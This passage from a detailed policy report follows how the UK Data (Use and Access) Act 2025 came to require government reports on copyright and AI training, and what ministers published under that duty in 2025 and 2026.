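The evidence for American influence is circumstantial. Russell quoted a speech Vice-President Vance gave in Paris in February, in which he said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. The passage Russell read did not mention copyright. Pannick pointed out that the Trump administration had dismissed the head of the US Copyright Office the day after she published a report on the importance of AI companies respecting copyright. Both examples show what the US government wanted, but not that the UK government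 agreed to it. The published terms of the trade deal set no rule on AI training.

The dates also count against the theory. Ministers named the opt-out as their preferred option in December 2024, a month before President Trump took office. Vallance used most of the government's later arguments against Kidron on 28 January, more than three months before the trade deal. American pressure might explain why ministers would not compromise in May and June, but it cannot explain why they opposed her in the first place. They wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, as the Conservatives had before them, and that gave them a domestic reason to oppose her.

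Those companies could also speak to the British government directly, without relying on the White House. According to Westminster Brief, Lord Forsyth complained on 11 June that the Prime Minister had entertained technology executives at Chequers, his country residence, the previous weekend. Jones answered that it was London Tech Week and that she saw no need to apologise for ministers' contact with the industry. Kidron said she did not object to the meetings, but complained that the creative industries had asked for one too and had not had a reply.

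## How did the duty to report get into the Act, and what does it require?

The government offered its critics a reporting duty more than a month before ping-pong began, and expanded it several times before the Bill passed. In early April 2025 ministers told members of Parliament they would commit to an economic impact assessment and a separate report on technical feasibility, according to PYMNTS's *U.K. Government Offers Concessions on Data Bill, But Can't Quell Opposition* (2025). Clement-Jones called the offer "a bit of a pig in a poke", meaning something people buy without looking at it first.

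By the end of April, ministers were offering more. Music Business Worldwide's *UK government to offer concessions on controversial AI copyright rules* repeats a *Guardian* story of 30 April that ministers had drafted amendments promising the assessment, along with reports on transparency, licensing and developers' access to data. Kidron told *The Guardian* that this was pushing the issue "into the long grass".

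Ministers had good reason to produce the assessment, because peers had asked for one in January and two Commons select committees had written jointly about it in February. But the timing, a week before a Commons vote, suggests that ministers also wanted a quieter debate. Complete Music Update (2025), a music trade publication, described it as an apparent attempt to reassure critics that ministers would deal with the problem later. It said the government would rather pass the Bill without MPs and pop stars attacking it in public.

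### The clauses of 7 May

Bryant introduced the duty in the Commons as new clauses 16 and 17, which became Commons Amendments 45 and 46. Amendment 45 required an economic assessment and Amendment 46 a report, both within 12 months of Royal Assent. According to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes on Commons Amendments* (2025), the report had to include proposals on technical measures for controlling the use of works, developers' access to data, transparency and licensing. MPs agreed to the assessment clause without a vote, as TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) shows.

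The same day, MPs approved a government amendment to the Bill's long title, the opening passage that lists what a bill does. According to TheyWorkForYou, the added words included "works protected by copyright and the development of artificial intelligence systems". Until June, ministers kept telling peers that copyright did not belong in this Bill, although the government's own amendment had put it in the title. They could still distinguish a duty to report from a change in the law.

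Bryant told MPs that the clauses were "binding commitments", and that everyone would "rightly rant and rave" if the government reported after a year that it had done nothing. When the Labour MP Alice Macdonald asked whether he could work faster, he said he did not want to promise an earlier date unless he was certain of meeting it (Westminster Brief), but the government promised one four weeks later.

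Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, said the government had in effect announced "a plan to respond to their own consultation". That was largely true, though the clauses set a date for the response, which the consultation had not done.

Spencer had tabled his own version, which would have required ministers to state by 16 September 2025 how copyright law applied to crawlers and AI models, and to publish plans by the same date for transparency and for helping smaller AI companies enter the market. By 1 July 2026 they would also have had to publish a standard for a digital watermark that identified licensed content. His version was quicker than the government's scheme and would have given copyright owners an official statement of the existing law, which Spencer said was the industry's main concern. But it too called for plans and statements, and it would not have made any developer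 disclose anything.

On 10 June Bryant said he was mystified that the Conservatives still objected, because their amendments were "almost exactly mirrored" by the government's. The government's clauses did cover most of the same subjects, several of which Spencer had welcomed, but they did not include the statement on existing law.

The day after the May debate, Complete Music Update's *UK's Data Bill passes without creative industries' demands* (2025) accepted some logic in dealing with all the copyright questions together. It objected that creators would have to wait a year for the reports and an unknown time after that for legislation, while AI companies went on scraping.

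### What ministers added in June

Peers had defeated the government twice more by 2 June, when Baroness Jones opened the next debate with three promises. Ministers would publish both documents within nine months instead of 12. The report would also cover enforcement and models trained overseas. If the documents were not ready after six months, the Secretary of State would report to Parliament on progress (UK Parliament).

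Jones said the two new subjects came from Kidron's original amendment. They correspond to the January clauses on overseas training and on enforcement by the Information Commission, both of which the Commons had deleted. The peers had wanted in January to impose duties on developers and a regulator, but were now getting a promise that ministers would report on those duties.

Kidron said she had heard nothing of these changes before the debate, although she had been privately asking the government for a compromise. She called the changes very welcome but said they "do not add up to a real change".

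Bryant told MPs the next day that the report and economic assessment would also cover the matters in the infringement statement that Kidron wanted in amendment 49F (Hansard). Jones had made peers a similar promise about the assessment. The government did not write either promise into the Bill, and the Act does not require ministers to estimate how much copying or infringement has taken place.

On 4 June Jones tabled her three promises as amendments 49H to 49M. UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be moved on Consideration of Commons Reason* shows that she moved that peers give up 49F and propose these government amendments in its place. Kidron moved to replace everything in that motion after the word "House" with an insistence on 49F. When peers voted for Kidron's wording, the government's amendments dropped out of the motion without a separate vote.

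On 10 June, Bryant told MPs that peers had never voted on the amendments. He then moved the same changes again in the Commons, where they were numbered 49P to 49T. The Lords accepted them the following day. UK Parliament has published the final wording.

| Subject | Text of 7 May | Final text | Amendments, 4 June and 10 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the assessment and the report | 12 months | 9 months | 49H and 49J; 49P and 49Q |
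| Enforcement | Not among the four subjects | A fifth subject, including enforcement by a regulator | 49K; 49R |
| AI systems developed outside the UK | No specific requirement | Ministers must make proposals about them under all five subjects | 49L; 49S |
| Progress statement | None | Due within six months, unless both documents are already out | 49M; 49T |

Few of the critics opposed the changes. Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, said the offer essentially took three months off the deadline, "with a progress statement and some expansion". Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative who chaired the Commons culture committee, said the inclusion of overseas training and enforcement "obviously should have happened from the start" (Westminster Brief). Wishart complained that the amendments did not address transparency. They did not strictly need to, because transparency had been one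 of the report's subjects since May, but he wanted a commitment to legislate on it.

TechRepublic's *UK Passes Data Bill Without Controversial AI Copyright Clause* calls the outcome a final compromise, and on 11 June Jones also listed the changes as evidence that ministers had compromised. Ministers had compromised on the contents and timing of a report, but had not moved any closer to a rule for developers.

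### Section 135: the economic impact assessment

The duty to report became sections 135, 136 and 137 of the Act. These sections are different provisions from the clauses numbered 135, 136 and 137 that peers passed in January.

Section 135(1) requires the Secretary of State to assess the economic impact in the UK of each of the four options in the December 2024 consultation paper, from leaving the law alone to the opt-out exception. The Secretary of State must publish the assessment and lay it before Parliament, which means formally presenting it to both Houses. This puts it on the parliamentary record but does not oblige either House to debate it.

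Subsection (2) allows ministers to assess other options too. Under subsection (3), they must assess how each option would affect copyright owners and the people who develop or use AI systems. The assessment must cover individuals and smaller businesses in both groups. Subsection (4) defines a micro business as one with fewer than ten staff, a small business as one with 10 to 49, and a medium-sized business as one with 50 to 249.

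The definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that can infer from its input how to produce predictions, digital content, recommendations or decisions, or how to influence its surroundings. This includes both chatbots and software that forecasts demand for electricity. Peers had left the term "AI model" undefined in all their ping-pong amendments. To "use" a system means to instruct it, so the effects on people who type questions into a chatbot also count.

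Vallance set out the government's interpretation in July 2025, in an answer published as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said the assessment would cover the consultation's options and any alternatives then under consideration, using evidence from the consultation responses and expert working groups.

Ministers did not have to choose between the options in the assessment. In April 2026, after the assessment was published, the government was asked whether an assessment without a preferred option fully met the duty. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that section 135 required an assessment of each of the four options and that ministers had provided one, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her reading fits the wording, which does not require a ranking or a recommendation.

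Section 135 is also narrower than one of Jones's descriptions of it. On 4 June she told peers that ministers would publish their proposals and "our economic impact assessment of them" (UK Parliament), but the section covers only the four options from 2024. If ministers proposed something new in their report, they would have to consider its likely effects under section 136 but would not have to publish an economic assessment of it.

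### Section 136: the report on copyright works

Section 136, in Part 7 of the Act, contains the more demanding duty. Subsection (1) requires the Secretary of State to publish a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI systems and lay it before Parliament. Under subsection (2), the report must consider the same four options and any alternatives the Secretary of State thinks appropriate.

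Subsection (3) lists the five subjects on which ministers must also make proposals.

- (a) Technical measures and standards for controlling the use of works and access to them. The Act gives metadata as an example, and tools such as robots.txt would also come under this heading.
- (b) The effect of copyright on developers' access to data. Developers had long complained about this, so ministers had to examine copyright as an obstacle as well as a protection.
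- (c) Disclosure by developers of their use of copyright works and of how they obtain them. Kidron put the same two points in her amendment 49D twelve days after the Commons approved this wording. She would have made developers disclose the information.
- (d) Licences for developers, including licences granted by and to individuals and smaller businesses. A freelance photographer's difficulty in selling a licence is as much a part of this as a newspaper group's deal with OpenAI.
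- (e) Ways of enforcing requirements and restrictions on the use of works and access to them, including through a regulator.

Ministers must "consider, and make proposals in relation to" each subject. This is the strongest wording in the duty, because it prevents them from publishing only a summary of the arguments. But the Act does not define a proposal, so a plan to leave enforcement to the courts would count as one. A minister could argue that a plan to collect more evidence on disclosure counted too, although it is hard to believe that peers had that in mind when they accepted the clause.

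Subsection (4), the addition on overseas training, requires ministers to consider AI systems developed outside the UK and make proposals about them for each of the five subjects. They could not, for example, propose a disclosure rule for companies training in Britain and ignore models trained in California. Kyle had told MPs in May that Britain lacked the power to control copying abroad, so the subsection obliged his department to say what it would do instead. The department could have proposed something as modest as talks with other governments.

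Under subsection (5), ministers must consider the likely effect of their proposals in the UK on copyright owners and on people who develop or use AI. They must again include individuals and smaller businesses. The Act gives none of these groups priority.

Subsection (6) requires ministers to "have regard to" the consultation responses received by the closing date, 25 February 2025. Ministers must take the responses into account but need not follow them. According to Kidron, most of the responses came from the creative industries, so the requirement was of some value to copyright owners. The subsection also allows ministers to draw on other evidence.

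Subsection (7) lets the government divide the report into two or more. Some of the trade press had expected four reports, one for each subject in the May text. The last two subsections define terms, including "web crawler", which means a program that can select websites to visit autonomously. That might exclude a simpler scraper that works through a fixed list of addresses, but the exclusion would hardly matter, because the Act mentions crawlers only as an example of how developers get access to works.

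### Section 137 and the deadlines

Section 137 requires the Secretary of State to lay a progress statement before Parliament within six months, unless both documents have already been published. The statement only has to describe progress towards publishing them, so ministers could comply without indicating what they intended to propose.

The time limits begin "with the day on which this Act is passed". The Bill received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, so that day counts as the first. Six months ended on 18 December 2025 and nine months on 18 March 2026. Hamlins' *How do we manage copyright law and AI*, a law firm's guide, gives 19 December and 19 March, which would be right if the count had started on 20 June.

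The sections did not come into force until 20 August 2025, according to Hamlins. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law across Europe, places them in the first of four stages in which the government planned to bring the Act into effect. The delay did not give ministers extra time, because the deadlines ran from the day the Act was passed.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) met both deadlines. It published the progress statement on 15 December 2025, three days early (DSIT, *Copyright and artificial intelligence progress report*, 2025). It published the other two documents on 18 March 2026, the last permitted day (DSIT, *Report and impact assessment on copyright and artificial intelligence*, 2026). The May text would have allowed it until 18 June. Since DSIT took until the last day, the cut from 12 months to nine probably brought publication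 forward.

### The working groups

Ministers also promised several groups that the Act does not mention. On 7 May Bryant said Kyle and the culture secretary would set up a taskforce on technical solutions, and working groups on the subjects of the report. He hoped for a simple system that would let creators assert their rights on every platform at once, and suspected that opt-out would then "look remarkably like opt-in".

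By June the government planned to set up two expert groups, one on transparency and one on technical solutions, with members from the creative industries and AI companies. Jones said their work would contribute to the report and the assessment. She also thought the groups might produce voluntary arrangements to use until ministers had a permanent solution.

On 10 June Bryant added a third group, made up of MPs and peers from different parties, to act as "an informal sounding board". Dame Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who chaired the committee of select committee chairs, complained that the government had emailed the idea to two of her colleagues late on a Friday night, at an inbox nobody was monitoring. She also worried about mixing policymaking with scrutiny, which is the job of the select committees. Bryant apologised for the email and said the group would not replace the committees.

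Dinenage called the parliamentary group "a distraction technique", though she promised to take part. She was more doubtful about talks between AI companies and copyright owners, which had collapsed under the previous government. She thought the talks failed because companies acting in bad faith were content with the status quo. The Act gave those companies no new reason to negotiate. It did not require the groups to meet, publish their advice or reach agreement, and ministers could complete the report without them.

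### What ministers did not have to do

Once ministers had published their proposals, they had no further duty under these sections. They did not have to report again, publish a draft bill or draft regulations, introduce a bill or make regulations. Jones and Bryant both said that legislation would follow the report. But when a Conservative MP asked Bryant on 10 June to confirm a timetable and a bill, Bryant declined, saying the MP knew he was not going to do that.

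The next day, Camrose cited press reports that the planned AI bill would be at least a year late. Jones then told peers that the government was considering the case for wider AI legislation, which she expected to deal with the creative sector (UK Parliament).

The duty to report placed no new obligations on developers. The Act gave a novelist no new right to find out whether a company had trained a model on her book, though she could read the government's proposals on disclosure.

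The Act sets no penalty for a late or poor report. If ministers had published nothing, or had left out one of the five subjects, a copyright owner could have asked the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. The court could have ordered ministers to comply, but it would have been very unlikely to rule on the quality of their proposals.

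## What did the government publish under the duty?

Ministers published three documents under the Act but did not propose a law on transparency in any of them. In March 2026 they dropped the opt-out exception as their preferred policy but chose nothing to replace it.

### The progress statement of December 2025

The first document mostly described how officials had handled the consultation. The government had received 10,112 responses through its online survey and more than 1,400 by email, and had promised that a person would read every response without using AI. The Intellectual Property Office, the agency responsible for copyright policy, assigned about 80 officials and analysts to this work. They noted the themes in each response and whether it was positive or negative. This showed which policies people tended to support together. More than 3,000 responses followed templates that campaigning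 organisations and individuals had circulated.

In December, officials counted preferences only from the online survey. For the March report, they also tried to include people who had answered by email, so the two sets of figures differ.

| Option | Online survey only (December 2025) | Survey and emails (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: the law stays as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1: a licence in every case | 88% | 81% |
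| 2: a broad exception | 0.5% | No figure, but the least popular option |
| 3: an exception with an opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| No preference | 1.5% | No figure |

The respondents chose to take part, and most came from the creative industries, so the percentages do not measure public opinion. Most technology companies favoured option 2 or 3, but on either count, more than nine in ten respondents wanted to keep the existing law or make it stricter.

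Many of those who chose option 1 wanted to keep the existing copyright law, with transparency measures to help them enforce it. Kidron took the same position.

The working groups had made less progress. In June 2025 Baroness Jones had told peers not to prejudge their work, but the groups did not meet until 24 November, more than five months after the Bill became law. The four groups covered technical controls, transparency, licensing and wider support for creatives, and had more than 50 members in total. Each had met once by the time of the statement. The transparency group was considering what legal disclosure duties might include without overburdening developers. Ministers had also held three roundtables with the creative and AI industries, one meeting with MPs and one with peers. The government reported only that it had "commenced work" on the economic assessment, which was due three months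 later.

### The opt-out exception and access to data

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is 150 pages long, according to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026). The report covers the five subjects in section 136 and what AI systems produce, which the Act did not require.

Ministers wrote that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but they did not rule it out. They proposed not to pursue option 2, the exception without an opt-out, "at this time", and did not adopt option 1. The existing law therefore continues, though ministers did not endorse keeping it permanently.

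The government said it would not introduce reforms to copyright law until it was "confident that they will meet our objectives for the economy and UK citizens". It set no date and did not say what evidence would make it confident. It said it was waiting because the two industries disagreed, the economic evidence was thin, and courts and governments abroad had yet to settle many of the same questions.

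Officials could not predict the effect of the opt-out exception because they did not know how many copyright owners would opt out. If most owners of valuable works did, developers would need almost as many licences as they do now. If opting out proved too difficult, especially for individuals, developers would get nearly as much free material as under option 2. Creators opposed the exception because they feared opting out would be too difficult, while several AI companies opposed it because they feared most owners of valuable works would opt out. Google supported a modified version of the opt-out exception, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued for a broad exception.

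Officials also doubted that an exception would bring much AI training to Britain. The large AI companies had told them that they trained their main models abroad, usually in the United States, partly because of copyright but also because of energy costs and the supply of computing power. UK law has more effect on smaller British firms that adapt existing models. For example, a start-up that fine-tunes an American model on medical papers has to copy the papers somewhere, and may not be able to afford to do so overseas.

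This helps to explain why ministers, having given up their preferred exception, promised to look further at a narrower one, the alternative that respondents suggested most often. It might cover scientific research, or work in the public interest such as detecting harmful material online. A company could then copy chemistry papers to build a tool that analyses them, but could not copy songs to build a music generator that competes with songwriters. Officials admitted that they would first have to define the exception and gather evidence on its effects. They were less keen on a broad exception with compulsory payment to owners, which India was considering, because they thought it would be hard to agree on a fair price.

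### Transparency

More than 90 per cent of survey respondents thought developers should disclose their sources, but they disagreed about how much detail to give. Many creative organisations wanted enough detail to identify individual works, while AI companies preferred general, voluntary statements. Some respondents proposed that developers publish a list of sources and give details of particular works to owners who asked. The News Media Association had earlier suggested a similar approach to MPs.

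Developers objected to listing every work, saying that a single item can contain several works with different owners, that much online material has no reliable metadata, and that they do not use everything they collect. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, said small firms could not afford to check such records by hand. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, told the government that documentation was not an undue burden with the right tools, and that the best-documented datasets on its site were also the most downloaded. Its evidence is about describing whole datasets, so it does not answer the objection to listing every work.

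Ministers agreed that greater transparency could help owners assert their rights. They proposed to work with industry and other experts, including developers from abroad, "to develop best practice on input transparency". They would also monitor the effects of the EU's rules and of a Californian law, in force since January 2026, that requires generative AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets. They put off deciding whether disclosure should be compulsory, saying only that the best practice would inform "any future potential legislation".

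Companies face no penalty for ignoring best practice, so Bryant's objection to transparency without enforcement applies more strongly here than it did to any of Kidron's ping-pong amendments.

### Technical measures

Officials described three kinds of tool for controlling access to works. The first, which includes robots.txt, applies to a website or part of one. The second puts metadata inside a file, so that an instruction not to train on a photograph can stay with it. The third is a register where owners list works they do not want developers to use.

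Metadata, registers and website controls all depend on cooperation. Social media platforms often strip metadata from files, and a register is useful only if developers consult it. The News Media Association said that some AI crawlers got around website controls by posing as human readers, switching IP addresses and evading bot-detection tests.

But the tools were improving without any new law. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, launched a service in July 2025 that blocks AI crawlers by default. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, was working on a new version of robots.txt that would let a site allow search indexing and refuse AI training without naming every crawler. In January 2025 peers had tried to give publishers the same choice by requiring separate crawlers for each purpose. The task force had not agreed, however,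 on how to treat retrieval, the use that worried news publishers most.

The government proposed to help industry develop best practice, encourage companies to adopt the tools the market produced, and keep the need for regulation "under review". This approach may be reasonable for the design of the tools, which changes quickly, but it does not help a copyright owner when a crawler ignores their instructions.

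### Licensing

The government found a growing AI licensing market that mainly benefited large companies. It cited research by CREATe, a University of Glasgow centre, which found that news publishers had made 68 per cent of the publicly announced deals between March 2023 and February 2025. OpenAI's deal with News Corp was worth an estimated £40 million a year, and smaller news deals about £4 million. The publisher HarperCollins had reportedly offered authors a deal worth $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher.

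Several groups representing individual creators said their members could not sell licences to AI companies. A collective licence might help, because one body could negotiate for thousands of people. The only such licences available in the UK for training generative AI were deals by Merlin, which represents independent record labels. The Copyright Licensing Agency was developing one for published works.

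Ministers proposed not to intervene in the licensing market "at this stage". Both industries had asked them to leave licensing to negotiation, but creative organisations had assumed that a transparency law would strengthen their position, and the government did not give them one. Its one practical offer was the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material. It planned to open a pilot version by summer 2026 with 12 cultural institutions. The exchange might help a museum with an archive to license, but it would do little for a writer whose books developers had already copied.

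### Enforcement, and systems developed abroad

The government thought the existing system for enforcing copyright was effective. An owner with a claim of up to £10,000 can use a small claims court without a lawyer and with little risk of paying the other side's costs. But the owner still has to prove that they own the copyright and that the developer infringed it, and the developer may be the only one with the evidence. Ministers proposed more work to identify such barriers and consider how to reduce them.

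The government was firmer about regulation, proposing that no new or existing regulator should oversee AI and copyright. Peers had wanted the Information Commission to do this. The government said a regulator would cost money and add to the rules for companies that already had to comply with the EU's. It would reconsider oversight if it introduced legislation on transparency, which it had not decided to do.

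The government largely left the question of systems developed abroad to the courts. In November 2025 the High Court had ruled on the remaining claims in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy if it contained copies of protected works, but that Stability's model contained none. Getty was appealing. A Munich court had also found that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics, so another model might be an infringing copy under the High Court's test.

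The government proposed not to change copyright law for overseas systems "at this time" and to discuss the problem with other governments, including at the World Intellectual Property Organization. It feared that companies would withhold their models if UK law applied to training abroad, which would hurt British start-ups that build on them. Vallance had made the same argument in January 2025. Officials also considered a rule like those for medicines and cars, under which a company could not sell a model in Britain unless it met British standards. They thought this would be complex to enforce and that the EU's version was too new to judge.

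The clearest proposal to change the law concerned computer-generated works, which section 136 does not mention. Since 1988 the UK, unlike most countries, has given copyright protection to works that a computer generates without a human author. Ministers proposed to abolish this protection unless evidence of its value emerged, but to keep copyright in works that people make with AI's help.

### The economic impact assessment

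In its assessment, the UK government compared options 1, 2 and 3 with option 0, the existing law. Officials used two versions of option 0 because licensing might develop in different ways even without a new law. In one, developers keep training in permissive countries and buy few licences for material that is openly available online. In the other, court rulings, foreign laws or better technical controls lead them to buy more.

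They then described the likely effects on owners, developers and users of AI, including small businesses in each group.

| Option | Copyright owners | AI developers | Users of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a licence in every case | More licensing income, unless developers leave the UK market | High compliance costs, worst for small firms | More trust in AI, but perhaps fewer models and higher prices |
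| 2: a broad exception | Less income and weaker incentives to create | The most attractive option for developers | Possibly more use of AI, though this is very uncertain |
| 3: an exception with an opt-out | Could gain or lose, depending on how well the opt-out works | More attractive than now, but less so than option 2 | Possibly more use of AI, depending on the details |

Officials did not name a preferred option or put a monetary value on any of these effects, so the assessment did not show how much any option would cost Kidron's industry. It was, however, far longer than the eight bullet points she had complained of in January 2025.

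It gives the creative industries' contribution to the economy in 2024 as £146 billion, including £62 billion from software and computer services. The AI sector contributed about £12 billion and might contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion a year by 2030. Wider use of AI across the economy might add between £55 billion and £140 billion in 2030.

Officials calculated the £20 billion to £90 billion range by taking the AI sector's size in 2024 and assuming that it would grow by between 10 and 40 per cent a year, roughly as earlier technologies from railways to mobile phones had done. The higher pair of figures comes from estimates of AI's effect on productivity by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. None of these figures measures the effect of a copyright policy. When discussing option 1, officials cited these totals alongside the risk that companies would withdraw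 their models, but they did not estimate how likely that was or how much of the total Britain would lose.

Only about 1 per cent of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that legal risks connected with copyright were preventing or delaying their use of AI. Worldwide, the market for training datasets was worth about 1 per cent of total investment in AI. Both figures suggest that copyright is a minor obstacle for most companies that use AI, though the second might change if developers had to license everything. Officials also knew of no leading general-purpose model trained in a UK data centre. They thought copyright was probably one barrier, and that energy costs and a shortage of computing power might be others.

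Some of the other evidence came from organisations with an interest in the result. In a technology trade association's survey of 500 people in the British AI industry, 83 per cent said a transparency requirement would probably delay new services. Officials noted that the association's members largely supported an exception.

Their own comments on transparency were more useful. They thought that summaries of training data were fairly practical, but that a list of every copyright work might not be feasible. They also acknowledged that the leading AI companies had not withdrawn their models from the EU in response to its transparency rules. This weakens the government's case against a similar rule in Britain, though it proves little about the more detailed disclosure that Kidron wanted.

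The government did not assess a transparency duty on its own. Option 1 combined transparency with a requirement to license works used abroad, and option 3 combined it with a new exception. Kidron and many respondents wanted to keep the existing law and add disclosure, but none of the four options did this. Ministers said that alternatives needed more development and chose not to assess any. Parliament still had no official estimate of the cost of transparency after a year of argument about it.

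Officials acknowledged the other weaknesses. They did not know how many owners would opt out, how American courts would rule, whether developers would come to rely less on copyright material, or how AI would affect jobs. They had commissioned research to build "a framework for quantifying" the effects of reform, so they did not yet have a way to calculate them. Any future bill would need its own full assessment.

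The assessment could not support a choice between the options. It shows that option 2 would probably be best for developers and worst for owners, and option 1 the reverse, but both industries had already said this in their responses. Officials could not say whether owners would gain or lose under option 3. That uncertainty was a good reason to stop preferring option 3, but it already existed when ministers made the option their first choice in December 2024.

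### Liz Kendall's statement

In a written statement on 18 March, Liz Kendall (2026), who had replaced Kyle as Secretary of State, told Parliament that the two documents fulfilled the government's commitment under the Act. She said the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out exception and that the government had listened. She also said the government no longer had any preferred option, a slightly broader position than the report's.

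She committed to doing what was right for the whole economy, helping creators control how others use their work, and unlocking the potential of AI. Both industries could support these aims, but the aims do not settle what to do when they conflict. She then announced four pieces of work.

- A consultation on digital replicas, which imitate a person's voice or appearance, would open in the summer.
- A taskforce on labelling AI-generated content would publish an interim report in the autumn.
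- A review would look at the tools creators have for controlling their work online, including best practice on input transparency.
- A working group would consider whether the government should help independent creators and small creative organisations to license their work.

The two with dates concern what AI systems produce. Kendall gave no date for the other two, which concern the use of works in training, the subject of the peers' amendments. Even the review of transparency would first consider "whether there is an appropriate role for Government" in filling any gaps it found.

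Kendall also cited a recent report by the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in support of taking time. The committee blamed the threat to creators on widespread unlicensed use and limited transparency, not on outdated law, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). That was much closer to Kidron's view of the problem than to ministers' view in 2024.

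### Did the report do what section 136 required?

The report met the Act's requirements in form. Ministers considered all four options and some alternatives, took account of the consultation, and discussed each of the five subjects in a section that ends with proposals. They also mentioned systems developed abroad under every subject, as the Act required, although on transparency they said only that foreign developers should help draw up best practice.

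Ministers proposed no changes to licensing or regulation. On disclosure, they proposed a process for developing best practice but did not say what developers should disclose. The report did not specify whether the government wanted copyright owners to have a list of websites, a search tool or answers to individual requests.

Ministers were also supposed to consider the likely effects of their proposals on owners, developers and users. Where they proposed further work, they said it would include considering the effects. The effects of best practice that nobody has written are hard to assess, but ministers faced that difficulty because they proposed so little. A court would probably not find a breach, but peers could fairly complain that they had expected more.

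Several lawyers thought the report had decided very little. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a post for the intellectual property blog IPKat, wrote that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" and would wait to see what happened in the courts, the economy and other countries. Kingsley Napley's *Copyright & artificial intelligence* (2026) found the outcome significant "not for what it introduces but for what it postpones". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard called the report a pause and reset, and thought its account of both sides' arguments more important than its conclusions. DLA Piper (2026) wrote that neither document set out any proposed changes to the law. That was true of AI training, but ministers did propose to abolish protection for computer-generated works.

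Creative organisations welcomed the government's reversal on the opt-out but were divided about the delay. Lewis Silkin's *Opt-out cop-out* (2026) reports that the chief executive of PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, welcomed the decision not to "weaken copyright law for the sole benefit of US tech giants". ALPSP (2026), an association of learned and professional publishers, called the analysis detailed and balanced and fully supported the government's commitment to evidence-based reform. UK Music, which represents the music industry, called the reversal a positive step in *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* but said that "ruling out bad policy is not the same as establishing a good one". The headline of *AI & Copyright* (2026), from the promotional merchandise trade body BPMA, described the creative industries as "in limbo".

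In *The UK's Copyright Report*, the lawyer Howley (2026) takes the view that the government's report offered less comfort to AI companies than to copyright owners. The Startup Coalition had asked for a broad exception, and some members of techUK, the technology industry's main trade association, had called the opt-out exception the minimum Britain needed to stay competitive. AI companies got neither exception, but they also avoided a disclosure law and a regulator. Very little had changed for large developers that trained their models in America.

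## Did the peers change government policy, and has transparency followed?

The March 2026 report and assessment almost certainly exist in their present form because of the peers. It is harder to say whether the peers caused ministers to stop preferring the opt-out exception, because ministers faced several other pressures to do so. The government has not adopted the disclosure rule the peers asked for.

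### The reporting duty

The Bill that ministers introduced in October 2024 did not mention copyright. Ministers added the reporting clauses only after the Lords had passed Kidron's provisions and a Commons committee had deleted them, and shortened the deadline only after losing two more votes in the Lords. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) gives the same order of events. The government's stated preference caused a backlash, which led to ping-pong between the two Houses until they settled on the report and the assessment.

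The peers secured a deadline for the government's response to its consultation, and a requirement that it assess all four options and make proposals on enforcement and on models trained abroad. Ministers would have responded anyway, since governments normally do and Vallance had promised in January 2025 to report to the Lords soon after the consultation closed, but their response would probably have come later and covered less.

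### Why ministers gave up the opt-out

The best evidence for the peers' influence comes from the Commons debate of 22 May 2025, three days after the Lords had passed 49D by its largest majority of the dispute. Kyle, who led for the government himself, told MPs he regretted that the consultation and the Bill had collided, and that by naming a preferred option he had appeared to some people to take a side before everyone felt heard. When a Labour MP asked him to confirm that the government had abandoned the opt-out, Kyle replied that he had once believed it could bring the two sides together, but "I now accept that that is not the case", according to TheyWorkForYou.

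Kyle's statement did not formally change policy, and Baroness Jones said eleven days later that ministers had an open mind. But he could hardly have gone back to recommending the opt-out after making it. Kendall made the change official ten months later. If the government really changed course in May 2025, the change of Secretary of State, the High Court's ruling in November and the Lords committee's report in March 2026 all came too late to have caused it.

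Sir Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, asked Kyle to credit the Lords, suggesting that without the peers' persistence Kyle might not have felt he had to come and set out his alternatives (Lewis, 2025, *DSIT*). Kyle acknowledged the point, though the co-operation he went on to praise concerned other parts of the Bill. He also said he had made many of the same statements before, "but not in the pointed way that I am doing now", so by his own account the dispute made him speak more plainly but did not change his mind.

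The peers may deserve more credit than that. On 7 May Bryant still hoped for a technical system so simple that opt-out would look like opt-in, which suggests that ministers had not given up on opt-out. Over the next two weeks the Lords defeated the government twice, and Labour MPs were becoming uneasy. Lord Russell, who watched the debate of 22 May with Kidron, counted 13 interventions on Kyle, nine of them from Labour backbenchers, and said every one expressed concern (UK Parliament). Only two Labour MPs then voted for 49D, so Kyle was in no danger of losing, but he had to defend his consultation to his own side in a debate that took place only because the Lords had sent the Bill back.

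Kyle also made a concession on the existing law. The consultation paper had called its application to AI training disputed, but he now described copyright law as "very certain" but "not fit for purpose". Kidron told the Lords on 2 June that ministers could no longer argue that the law was uncertain. Clement-Jones thought the new position was worse, and he had a point, since a minister who calls the law unfit presumably wants to replace it rather than just clarify it. Kyle had given up the opt-out but had not accepted Kidron's view that the existing law only needed enforcing.

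In the same debate, Lord Liddle said that Kidron had already won. This was a good prediction about the opt-out, but it is weak evidence of what caused the change. Liddle was asking peers to stop, so he had a reason to be generous about what they had achieved. Kidron replied that she hoped this meant he expected one of her amendments to reach the Bill, "because that is what winning looks like to me", but none did.

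### The other causes

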